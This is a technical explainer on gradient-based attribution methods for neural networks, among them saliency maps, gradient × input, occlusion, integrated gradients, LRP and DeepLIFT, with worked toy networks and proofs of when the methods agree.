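# Gradient-based attribution methods and saliency maps in neural networks: when they agree and how to test them

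## Saliency maps, gradients and attributions

A saliency map shows how sensitive a neural network's output is to each pixel of an image. Computer vision researchers introduced it to explain image classifiers, which score a photograph for each of many classes, such as "greyhound" or "soup bowl". The same computation works for words, laboratory measurements or any other input represented as numbers. An attribution instead divides the network's output among the input features, giving each a positive or negative share. Both usually start from the derivative of the output with respect to the input, and several methods that seem unrelated give identical scores on some networks. Stating when they agree requires stricter definitions than most authors use.

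### Layers, logits and derivatives

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each unit j in a layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ, and applies a simple function, the activation, to the result. Training sets the weights w and the bias b, a constant that does not depend on the input. The most common activation in work on attribution is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

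The partial derivative ∂S/∂xᵢ is the rate at which an output S changes when feature xᵢ changes slightly and the other features are held fixed. The input gradient is the vector of these partial derivatives for one chosen output, with their signs kept. Backpropagation computes this vector in one pass from the output back to the input. Each partial derivative equals a sum over all paths from that feature to the output, where each path contributes the product of the weights and activation slopes along it. A ReLU has slope 1 for positive inputs and slope 0 for negative inputs, so every path through an inactive ReLU contributes zero.

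In the one-unit network S = 3 · ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1), the sum inside the ReLU is 1 at the input (1, 2), so the unit is active, S is 3 and the input gradient is (6, −3). At (1, 4) the sum is −1, so S and both its partial derivatives are 0.

### The saliency map in the narrow sense

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a linear classifier, S(I) = wᵀI + b, where I is the image written out as one long vector. There the size of a weight tells how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it (the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of that function are the input gradient at I₀. The saliency map displays their sizes. For a grey image the value at pixel (i, j) is the absolute value of the partial derivative. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one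 for each of red, green and blue, and the map keeps the largest in absolute value:

Mᵢⱼ = maxₖ |∂S/∂Iᵢⱼₖ|, where k runs over the colour channels.

A pixel with derivatives 0.02, −0.5 and 0.1 therefore gets the value 0.5. The whole map costs a single backward pass.

Here S is the logit of the class in question. Simonyan and colleagues used logits in a companion method, which generates an image that maximises a class score, because an optimiser can raise the probability of a class just by lowering the logits of the others. The same concern applies to saliency maps. The gradient of the softmax probability P꜀ is P꜀(∇S꜀ − Σₘ Pₘ∇Sₘ), where m runs over all the classes, so a map computed from the probability also depends on the logit gradients of every competing class.

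Simonyan and colleagues interpreted a large value as marking a pixel that needs to change very little to move the score a lot. They expected such pixels to lie on the object, and they entered the maps in the localisation task of ILSVRC-2013, a contest on photographs from the ImageNet collection. They took the most salient 5 per cent of pixels as a sample of the foreground, used an algorithm that groups pixels by colour to grow a region from them, and drew a box around that region. The method had a top-5 error of 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, which, unlike theirs, was trained on location labels. This is fair evidence that the maps carry information about where the object is, though the colour segmentation also contributed to the result. It is much weaker evidence about what drove the class score, since a classifier can also rely on the background.

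Two steps in the definition discard information. Taking the maximum over the colour channels loses which channel had the steepest slope. Taking the absolute value loses the slope's sign, which shows whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score. Because the sign is lost, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) left saliency maps out of their comparison in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*.

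Many authors use the term much more loosely. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists "sensitivity map", "pixel attribution map", "feature relevance" and "feature contribution" as other names for the same family of methods, and calls the 2013 technique "Vanilla Gradient". Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, use "Simonyan's saliency map" for the signed gradient. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, state in a caption that the original method took the two-norm (the square root of the sum of squares) across the colour channels, but the 2013 paper takes the maximum. In an older branch of computer vision, a saliency map predicts where people look first and has nothing to do with classifiers. Below, "saliency map" refers only to the 2013 definition, and "heatmap" refers to any other picture of feature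 scores.

### Attribution, baseline and completeness

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution for a network F at an input x, relative to a baseline input x′, as a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of feature xᵢ to the prediction F(x). They argue for using a baseline because people assign blame to a cause by comparing the outcome with what would have happened in the absence of that cause, which the baseline represents.

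Researchers must choose an input to represent absence. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image for object recognition and a vector of zeros for text. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) also lists the average of the data, a random training example, a blurred copy of the image and a paraphrase of the sentence. The meaning of an all-zero input depends on how the images were preprocessed. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the average training image from the images they trained their network on, so a zero input to that network represents the average image, and a black pixel has a negative value.

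Completeness is the requirement that the scores add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input:

Σᵢ aᵢ = F(x) − F(x′).

Completeness is also called "summation to delta" or, in game theory, "efficiency". For example, the linear model S(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b has S(0) = b at a zero baseline. The difference to attribute is therefore S(x) − b = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, which is exactly the sum of the scores wᵢxᵢ. The bias cancels because it is also present at the baseline.

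Completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions. A method that assigned the entire difference to the first feature and nothing to the rest would satisfy it, so a violation shows that the scores are wrong, but satisfying it doesn't show that they are right. Sundararajan and colleagues call it a sanity check. They suggest picking a baseline whose score is close to zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the output itself and the reader can mostly ignore the baseline.

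The simplest candidate for an attribution is gradient × input, aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ, which multiplies each partial derivative by the value of its feature. On the one-unit network at (1, 2) it gives (6, −6). Sundararajan and colleagues motivate it by analogy with linear models, which people debug by looking at each coefficient times its feature value. The gradient is the closest thing a deep network has to those coefficients. Shrikumar and colleagues justify it by a Taylor expansion. If the network were linear from x to zero, S(0) would equal S(x) − Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ, so the scores estimate how the output would change if the input went to zero. Gradient × input therefore has a baseline, the zero vector, although computing it doesn't involve evaluating the network there.

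### Slope and share

The input gradient and an attribution belong to two different questions. One is how the output would change if a feature changed slightly: a question about slope. The other is how much of the present output, compared with the baseline, is due to each feature: a question about share. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the gap with a toy model of two investments. The capital after ten years is

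C = 1.05 x₁ + 10 x₂,

and the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first investment and 1,000 into the second.

| Investment | Amount | Slope | Share of C, zero baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 100,000 | 1.05 | 105,000 |
| x₂ | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

The total is 115,000. (The paper gives the share of x₂ as 1,000, but it must be 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 to fit the total.) An extra dollar is better invested in x₂, where it grows to 10 dollars, than in x₁, where it grows to 1.05. But x₁ supplied about 91 per cent of the existing capital. A saliency map of this model ranks x₂ first, while gradient × input ranks x₁ first. Both rankings are correct, and the model is too simple for depth or non-linearity to explain the disagreement.

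Slopes change with the units of the inputs, but shares measured from a zero baseline do not. If the investor in the example records x₂ in thousands of dollars, its slope jumps from 10 to 10,000 while its share stays at 10,000 dollars. This matters a great deal for a table that mixes ages with incomes, but little for pixels, which all use one scale. Shares do change with the baseline. If the 100,000 dollars would have sat in the first investment in any case, the sensible baseline is (100,000, 0). The share of x₁ is then zero and x₂ accounts for the whole difference of 10,000, while the slopes are still 1.05 and 10.

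In a non-linear network, a feature can have a gradient of zero and still account for the whole change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, because a small change in x doesn't affect the output. But the output has risen by 1 from the baseline at x = 0, and x is the only feature, so its attribution has to be 1. Gradient × input gives 2 × 0 = 0, so it fails as an attribution here even though the gradient is correct.

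The difference also appears in images. Kindermans and colleagues trained a small ReLU network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose background pixels are zero. For a picture of a four, the gradient was large in the gap between the two upright strokes at the top, which the researchers found sensible because ink there would turn the four into a nine. Multiplying the gradient by the input hides this, because an empty pixel scores zero whatever its gradient. The resulting heatmap sits almost entirely on the strokes. It also looks crisper, and Kindermans and colleagues attribute part of the crispness to those zeros. Ancona and colleagues raise the same doubt about photographs, where it is unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the image itself. Multiplying almost anything by a picture produces a heatmap that resembles the picture.

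Ancona and colleagues call attribution "local" when it measures slopes and "global" when it measures shares. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) adopts this split and classes gradient × input as global. The terms are confusing because many others, including Sarpong and Commey, call a method local when it explains a single prediction, and every method mentioned so far does that. Classing gradient × input as global is also debatable, because the method is meant to measure shares but uses only the network's slope at one point. That is enough for a linear model, but for any other model the result is an estimate whose quality depends on how the network behaves between the baseline and the input.

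An attacker needs slopes to build an adversarial example, which is an image altered too slightly for most people to notice but enough to change the classifier's answer. Shares are closer to what most people want when they ask for an explanation, as Ancona and colleagues also say. The *Saliency Maps* chapter makes nearly the same distinction, between methods that use only the gradient and methods that compare the image with a reference image.

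### What "reduces to a saliency map" can mean

Papers often report that one method "reduces to" another, or is "equivalent" to it. Applied to saliency maps, the phrase can carry at least four meanings:

- The scores are the same vector as the input gradient, entry by entry. Taking absolute values, and the maximum over colour channels, then gives the saliency map exactly.
- The scores equal the input gradient times a constant. A classifier with two classes often has a single logit S and turns it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of S, so the two heatmaps look identical once the software has stretched each to its own full colour range. The constant differs from image to image, however. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, which makes comparisons of raw scores between images unsafe.
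- The scores equal the input gradient after multiplication by the input. In other words, the method reduces to gradient × input.
- The scores put the features in the same order as the saliency map does, although the numbers differ. This is all that matters to a test that deletes features from the highest score down and watches the output.

Attribution scores that equal the gradient, or are a positive multiple of it, rank features in the same order as the saliency map when both are sorted by absolute value. Sorting by signed value can give a different order. For a gradient of (3, −5, 1), the first feature ranks highest by signed value, but the second ranks highest by absolute value.

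Multiplying by the input does not in general preserve any of this, and in the investment example it reverses the order. It is harmless when all features have the same positive value, because the input is then a constant factor. Inputs made of zeros and ones are an intermediate case. Shrikumar and colleagues worked with DNA sequences in which four numbers encode each position, with a one for the letter present and zeros for the three absent letters. There gradient × input equals the gradient for the letters present and zero for the others, so it discards the gradient's information about possible mutations.

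Most of the proved results concern the gradient multiplied by the input. A basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the layers in proportion to each unit's contribution. Kindermans and colleagues prove that this rule gives the gradient times the input in networks with ReLUs and max-pooling (a layer that keeps the largest of several neighbouring values), provided the biases count as extra inputs. They describe LRP under these conditions as equivalent to "the saliency map multiplied with the input". Shrikumar and colleagues had the same reduction for LRP and named it gradient × input, as did Ancona and colleagues, and Sarpong and Commey include it among the known reductions, for ReLU networks without biases. None of these results yields the saliency map itself, so a summary that leaves out the multiplication by the input is false.

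A saliency map can be computed from gradient × input scores if the input is known. Dividing each score by the value of its feature gives the input gradient, and taking absolute values and then the maximum over channels gives the saliency map. This doesn't work for a feature whose value is zero, because its score is zero whatever the gradient is, so the gradient can't be recovered from the score.

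## How the main attribution methods are computed

Gradient × input takes one backward pass and uses the network's slope at a single point. Occlusion, integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT go about the task differently: they change the input, follow a path of inputs, or change the rule for passing back through the activations. A small network that Sundararajan and colleagues built for a counterexample can serve as a test case for all of them:

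A(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)).

At the input (3, 1), all three ReLUs are active, the output is 1, and the gradient is (1, −1). At the zero baseline, the output is 0, so a complete attribution must sum to 1. Gradient × input gives (3, −1), which sums to 2.

### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether an image classifier recognises an object itself or relies on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped when the square covered the dog's face, and the top answer became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. In a picture of a car, the strongest response in the last convolutional layer was to the text on the car, but the class probability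 depended most on the wheel.

The single-feature version, which Ancona and colleagues call Occlusion-1, replaces one feature at a time with zero:

aᵢ = S(x) − S(x with xᵢ set to 0).

Occluding N features one at a time takes N + 1 forward passes and no backward pass. A 224 by 224 pixel image needs 50,177 passes if all the colour channels of a pixel are set to zero together. Occluding larger squares takes fewer passes but also changes the attributions. In Ancona and colleagues' example, the heatmap concentrates on the main subject only when the squares are large.

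Each occlusion score is easy to interpret because it is the difference between two actual outputs of the network. On network A, removing x₁ lowers the output from 1 to 0 and removing x₂ raises it from 1 to 2, so the scores are (1, −1). They add up to 0, which violates completeness, a property that occlusion does not enforce.

Occlusion can also miss features when either one alone is enough to produce the output. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate this with a network that computes y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). The output is 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1). Setting either input back to zero from (1, 1) leaves the output at 1, so both features score zero, although together they account for the whole change. The gradient at (1, 1) is also zero. Shrikumar and colleagues call this the saturation problem.

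### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a method with two properties. It should give credit to a feature even where the output has gone flat. It should also satisfy "implementation invariance", meaning that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. Gradients have the second property but not the first. Integrated gradients keeps the gradient and evaluates it at many points between the baseline x′ and the input x:

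aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and the integral is the average partial derivative along the straight line between them. Completeness follows because S changes at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂S/∂xᵢ as α grows, and integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives S(x) − S(x′).

In the saturated network, the output rises along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) until α = 1/2 and then stays flat. Each partial derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so each feature gets 0.5. In network A, the sum inside the outer ReLU is 3α − 1 − α = 2α − 1, which is positive only on the second half of the line, so the scores are (1.5, −0.5).

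In practice, software replaces the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points, each of which requires one forward and one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 per cent of the correct one, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They recommend comparing the sum of the scores with S(x) − S(x′) and adding points if the two differ too much. This check matters for the saturated network, where their summation formula gives a total of 0.9 with 20 points and 0.993 with 300, if the slope of a ReLU at zero is taken to be 0.

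Paths other than the straight line also give complete attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to features that play the same role in the function and have the same values. Another option is to average attributions over several paths. For min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), the straight line from zero gives the whole change of 1 to x₁, the smaller input. Changing one feature at a time from zero to its input value, and averaging over both orders, gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers is "somewhat subjective".

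### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduces a method that splits a classifier's output into one signed score per pixel, so that a human expert can check the classifier's answer. The method works backward from the output unit and gives each unit a score, called its relevance. The output unit's relevance is the output itself. The main constraint, called conservation, is that the relevances in every layer must add up to the same total.

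Many rules conserve relevance, and some of them are useless. Bach and colleagues give the example of sharing out the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. Every pixel then gets the same sign as the output, so none can count as evidence against the class. Their alternative is to share in proportion to the signed contributions. This lets a pixel's score be negative, but it breaks down when positive and negative contributions cancel and the denominator is zero. The epsilon rule adds a small number ε to prevent that. For a unit i and the units j that it feeds,

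rᵢ = Σⱼ [wⱼᵢxᵢ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))] · rⱼ, with zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ.

The whole calculation takes one forward pass, to obtain the activations, and one backward pass.

In network A, the output unit has relevance 1. Its two inputs contribute 3 and −1 and its bias contributes −1, for a total of 1. With a negligible ε, the inputs therefore receive relevances of 3 and −1, which pass unchanged through the inner ReLUs to x₁ and x₂. The remaining −1 stays with the bias, so the feature scores add up to 2 rather than 1.

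A large ε also absorbs relevance. With ε = 1 at the output unit alone, the denominator doubles and the scores shrink to (1.5, −0.5). *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* describes using ε = 1 in the fully connected layer of a tissue classifier and a different LRP rule in the convolutional layers. A published heatmap labeled "LRP" may thus combine several rules, so results about the epsilon rule may not apply to it.

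### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT to handle saturation without the many passes that integrated gradients requires, and to remove sudden jumps in the scores. In their example of a jump, a single unit computes y = ReLU(x − 10). When x rises from just below 10 to 10.1, the output rises from 0 to only 0.1, but the gradient × input score jumps from 0 to 10.1.

DeepLIFT starts with a forward pass on the baseline, which records a reference activation for every unit. A second forward pass, on the input, gives each unit's difference from its reference, Δ. The backward pass then uses "multipliers" in place of derivatives. In a linear layer the multiplier is the weight. Under the Rescale rule, the multiplier of an activation function is its change in output divided by its change in input, Δf/Δz. Multiplying along each path and adding up over the paths gives one multiplier per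 feature, and the feature's score is that multiplier times xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Written in the same form as LRP, the rule is

rᵢ = Σⱼ [wⱼᵢΔxᵢ / Δzⱼ] · rⱼ,

and it starts from S(x) − S(x′) at the output. The bias is the same in both forward passes, so it cancels in Δzⱼ and receives nothing. If Δzⱼ is close to zero, the ordinary slope replaces the ratio. The cost is two forward passes and one backward pass, and inputs that share a baseline can share its forward pass.

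At x = 10.1, with a baseline of zero, the unit with the bias of −10 gets a multiplier of 0.1/10.1, and its input gets a score of 0.1, which equals the change in output. In the saturated network, the sum inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 while the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio of output change to input change is 1/2, so each input scores 0.5, as with integrated gradients. In network A, the outer ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1. The ratio is again 1/2, and the scores are (1.5, −0.5).

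How much these problems matter depends on the network. When Shrikumar and colleagues used attribution scores to choose which pixels of an MNIST digit to erase, integrated gradients did about as well as gradient × input, and they concluded that saturation and thresholds were not common failures there. Thresholds mattered on simulated DNA, where the network had to detect short patterns that proteins bind to. Gradient × input scores jumped once a stretch of DNA matched a pattern well enough, then hardly distinguished good matches from better ones.

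The Rescale rule can also miss an input's contribution. In the network that Shrikumar and colleagues use to compute min(x₁, x₂), it assigns the whole value to the smaller input. They offer a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately and, in this example, splits the value equally between the two inputs.

### A common form: replacing the activation slopes

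In symbols, the sum over paths that backpropagation computes is

∂S/∂xᵢ = Σₚ (∏ w) · (∏ f′(z)).

Here p runs over the paths from xᵢ to the output. Ancona and colleagues replace each activation slope f′(z) with some other function g(z) and leave everything else alone:

∂ᵍS/∂xᵢ = Σₚ (∏ w) · (∏ g(z)).

The paper proves that LRP and DeepLIFT both have this form. Let z̄ be the value of z at the baseline. The last column of the table gives g for one unit with a tanh activation, which is S-shaped, at z = 2 and z̄ = 0.5.

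| Method | g(z) | Multiply the result by | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | f′(z) | xᵢ | 0.07 |
| LRP | f(z)/z | xᵢ | 0.48 |
| DeepLIFT | (f(z) − f(z̄))/(z − z̄) | xᵢ − x′ᵢ | 0.33 |

On a graph of the activation function, the gradient uses the slope of the tangent at z. LRP uses the slope of the line from the origin to the curve at z, and DeepLIFT uses the slope of the line between the curve's points at z̄ and z. At z = 2, the tangent is nearly flat because tanh levels off, while the other two lines are steeper because they span the curve's earlier rise.

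The form applies to fully connected, convolutional, recurrent and pooling layers, as long as the network never multiplies one activation by another. It also makes both methods easy to program. Ancona and colleagues replace f′ with g in ordinary backpropagation, then multiply the result by the input or by its difference from the baseline.

**Proof for LRP.** Assume that ε is small enough to ignore and that each denominator counts the bias once, as in the formula for the epsilon rule. For any unit i in any layer, let xᵢ be its activation and Dᵢ be ∂ᵍS/∂xᵢ with g(z) = f(z)/z. We prove that rᵢ = xᵢDᵢ for every unit by induction from the output layer down.

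The chosen output unit has activation S and relevance S. Its D is the derivative of S with respect to itself, which is 1, so the claim holds. The other output units have r = 0 and D = 0.

Now suppose that the claim holds for every unit j in some layer, so that rⱼ = xⱼDⱼ = f(zⱼ)Dⱼ. For a unit i in the layer below, the LRP rule gives

rᵢ = Σⱼ (wⱼᵢxᵢ/zⱼ) · f(zⱼ)Dⱼ = xᵢ · Σⱼ wⱼᵢ · (f(zⱼ)/zⱼ) · Dⱼ = xᵢ · Σⱼ wⱼᵢ g(zⱼ) Dⱼ.

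Every path from i to the output first goes through one of the units j, which contributes the factor wⱼᵢ g(zⱼ), and then follows one of the paths that make up Dⱼ. The last sum therefore equals Dᵢ, so rᵢ = xᵢDᵢ. Repeating this step down to the input layer proves the result for the features.

**Sketch for DeepLIFT.** The same argument works with differences. Suppose that rⱼ = ΔxⱼDⱼ in one layer. The layer below receives the fractions wⱼᵢΔxᵢ/Δzⱼ of rⱼ, and Δxⱼ/Δzⱼ is the factor g in the table. Ancona and colleagues use a shorter argument. DeepLIFT's multipliers already combine by the chain rule, so it is enough to check that the multiplier is w for a linear step and Δf/Δz for an activation. The Rescale rule does not cover max-pooling, which has several inputs. Ancona and colleagues keep its ordinary gradient, as the public DeepLIFT software did.

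For a ReLU, f(z)/z equals the slope, which accounts for LRP's agreement with gradient × input on ReLU networks.

### Averaging along the path or at each activation

Integrated gradients uses ordinary slopes and has no factor g of its own. At every point on the line from the baseline to the input, it multiplies the slopes along each path through the network, then averages the products over the line. DeepLIFT instead averages the slope of each activation separately and then multiplies the averages, which can give different results.

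Sundararajan and colleagues put the objection to DeepLIFT in terms of the chain rule, which they say fails for slopes over a finite step. In a simple chain of functions with one input each it actually holds, because the middle term cancels: (Δf/Δh) · (Δh/Δx) = Δf/Δx. The inequality that Sundararajan and colleagues print is of this kind and is really an equality. Their conclusion is still right for networks whose units have several inputs, as their counterexample shows. It compares network A with

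B(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

The two networks subtract the 1 at different stages, but their outputs are the same for every input. When x₁ is below 1 both outputs are zero, and otherwise the two formulas coincide. Working through the rules at (3, 1) with a zero baseline gives these scores:

| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Occlusion | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
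| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| LRP, bias in the denominator | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| LRP, bias left out | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| DeepLIFT | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |

DeepLIFT's scores add up to the correct total of 1 in both networks, but the split between the inputs differs. In network B, the inner ReLU on x₁ goes from 0 to 2 while its input goes from −1 to 2, a ratio of 2/3. The outer ReLU and its input both go from 0 to 1, a ratio of 1. The product is 2/3, which gives x₁ a score of 2. Along the line of inputs, however, the inner ReLU is active for the last two thirds and the outer ReLU only for the last half. Both are therefore active for half the line, so the correct average of the product is 1/2 and the correct score is 1.5. Averaging each slope over the line before multiplying would also be wrong, because it gives 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 instead of 1/2.

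Sundararajan and colleagues consider such differences a defect, because training could produce either network and a user would have no reason to care which. Their argument is convincing if the attribution is meant to explain the function, but less so if it is meant to describe how a particular network computes that function. They make the same criticism of LRP, but the table shows that on these two networks it applies only to the version that leaves the bias out of the denominator.

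Ancona and colleagues compared DeepLIFT with integrated gradients on classifiers of digits, photographs and film reviews. They judged DeepLIFT a good and faster approximation of integrated gradients, except in a recurrent network that multiplies activations. Their test measured how well each method's scores predict the change in output when random sets of features are set to zero. Similar results on this test suggest that the two methods give similar scores, but don't prove that the scores match feature by feature.

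*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* gives a theoretical reason why DeepLIFT and integrated gradients are close. For a single unit y = f(z), where z = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b, integrated gradients can be applied with the layer directly below as the input. As the unit's inputs move in a straight line from their baseline values, z moves at a constant rate from its baseline value z̄. The partial derivative for input i is wᵢf′(z), and the average of f′(z) along this path is Δf/Δz, where Δ is the change from baseline. The attribution is therefore wᵢΔxᵢ · Δf/Δz, which is the same as the Rescale rule's. The paper concludes that DeepLIFT amounts to "layerwise Integrated Gradients".

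This equality also holds for a whole network with one hidden layer and a linear output, because the integrated gradients of a weighted sum are the weighted sum of the integrated gradients. It does not always hold for deeper networks. DeepLIFT in effect uses a separate straight line in each layer, from that layer's baseline activations to its actual ones, whereas integrated gradients uses a single straight line through the inputs and computes the hidden activations from the points along it.

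In network B, ReLU(x₁ − 1) stays at zero for the first third of the true path while ReLU(x₂) is already rising, which keeps the outer ReLU at zero until halfway. DeepLIFT replaces this path with a straight line between the hidden values (0, 0) and (2, 1), along which the outer ReLU is always active. In a larger network, such a line can even pass through combinations of activations that no input produces. Checking completeness won't reveal the error, because DeepLIFT's scores add up to the correct total whichever path the activations took.

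## Exact agreement in linear networks and ReLU networks without biases

DeepLIFT and integrated gradients disagree on network B because its ReLUs switch on at different points between the baseline and the input. This can't happen in a linear model, which has no ReLUs. In a ReLU network without biases, no ReLU switches along the straight line from the zero input to the actual input. The network therefore behaves like a linear model on that line, and gradient × input, LRP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients all give the same scores. Occlusion can give different scores because it evaluates the network at inputs off the line.

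### Linear models

In the linear model S(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b, the partial derivative for feature i is wᵢ at every input, so gradient × input is wᵢxᵢ. With a zero baseline, the other attribution methods arrive at the same number:

- Integrated gradients averages the constant slope wᵢ and multiplies it by xᵢ.
- Occlusion sets xᵢ to zero, which removes the term wᵢxᵢ from the output and changes nothing else.
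- DeepLIFT has no activation to rescale, so its multiplier is wᵢ.
- LRP starts with the relevance S(x) at the output and passes the fraction wᵢxᵢ/S(x) of it to feature i. The bias keeps the remaining b.

The saliency map gives |wᵢ|, whatever the input, so it can rank the features in a different order, as in the investment example.

Ancona and colleagues prove this agreement for linear models and for networks that behave linearly on the inputs of a particular task. A network with many layers but no activation functions is still a linear model, because the product of its weight matrices is a single matrix. With a nonzero baseline x′, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and occlusion that replaces xᵢ with x′ᵢ all give wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Gradient × input and LRP don't use a baseline, so they still give wᵢxᵢ.

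Five methods can agree and still mislead a reader about the data. In *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) argue that LRP and two methods related to the input gradient do not produce the theoretically correct explanation even for a linear model. Kindermans and colleagues had described the underlying problem in 2016, treating the data as a signal mixed with distractors, which are patterns that vary independently of the signal. A good set of weights must respond to the signal and cancel the distractors, so a large weight may serve only to cancel a distractor.

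Suppose that x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where s is the signal and n is an unrelated disturbance. The model S = x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly. For s = 1 and n = 5, all five methods attribute 6 to x₁ and −5 to x₂. The share of −5 is correct because the model subtracts x₂, but it would be wrong to conclude that x₂ contains part of the signal, since x₂ on its own contains no information about s.

Kindermans and colleagues saw a related effect when they added random noise to handwritten digits. The gradient heatmap stayed fairly stable as the noise increased, while the LRP heatmap, which equals gradient × input in their network, got worse. The noise makes the background pixels non-zero, so their gradients contribute to the LRP scores.

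### LRP in ReLU networks

A network with two hidden units and no biases will serve as the example from here on:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂), f = 3h₁ + h₂.

At the input (2, 1), h₁ is 1, h₂ is 4 and f is 7. Both ReLUs are active, so near this input f = 3(x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + 2x₂) = 4x₁ − x₂. The gradient is (4, −1), so gradient × input is (8, −1).

LRP starts with a relevance of 7 at the output. The hidden units h₁ and h₂ contribute 3 and 4 to the output, so these are their relevances. The weighted inputs to h₁ sum to 2 − 1 = 1, so h₁ passes 2/1 of its relevance to x₁ and −1/1 to x₂, or 6 and −3. The weighted inputs to h₂ sum to 2 + 2 = 4, so h₂ passes half of its relevance, 2, to each input. The totals are 6 + 2 = 8 for x₁ and −3 + 2 = −1 for x₂, the same as gradient × input.

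The proof by Shrikumar and colleagues shows why this happens in every such network. Let xᵢ stand for the activation of any unit i, in whatever layer. An active ReLU passes on its input unchanged, so the denominator zⱼ in the LRP rule is simply xⱼ, and two steps of the rule give

rᵢ = Σⱼ Σₖ (wⱼᵢxᵢ/xⱼ) · (wₖⱼxⱼ/xₖ) · rₖ,

where j and k run over the active units of the next two layers. The activation xⱼ appears once below the line and once above it, so it cancels. If k is the output unit, its relevance rₖ equals xₖ, and that cancels too. What remains is

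rᵢ = xᵢ · Σⱼ wₖⱼwⱼᵢ.

The sum adds the products of the weights along each active path from i to the output, which is how backpropagation computes ∂S/∂xᵢ. In a deeper network, the activations of every intermediate layer cancel in the same way. An inactive ReLU contributes nothing to the layer above, so it receives no relevance and passes none on, just as it blocks the gradient. Max-pooling sends all the relevance and all the gradient to the largest value.

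Kindermans and colleagues conclude from their own proof of this result that LRP validly decomposes the function the network computes. The cancellation depends on several conditions that published uses of LRP do not always meet.

**A negligible ε.** With a positive ε, each unit shrinks the relevance passing through it by the factor |z|/(|z| + ε), so the activations no longer cancel exactly. Units with small |z| lose the most. In the example, the same ε in both layers gives these scores:

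| ε | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 7.301 | −0.765 | 6.536 |
| 1 | 4.025 | 0.088 | 4.113 |

With ε = 1, the score of x₂ changes sign. Its negative part comes through h₁, where z is 1 and ε halves the relevance, while its positive part comes through h₂, where z is 4 and ε reduces the relevance by only a fifth. Whether a given ε is small therefore depends on the size of the activations. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies ε = 0.1 in every layer of a ReLU network for the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic system of three equations. The resulting scores resemble gradient × input but are smoother, which the paper attributes to the relatively large ε. As Shrikumar and colleagues observe, the scores approach gradient × input as ε goes to zero, and gradient × input requires no division.

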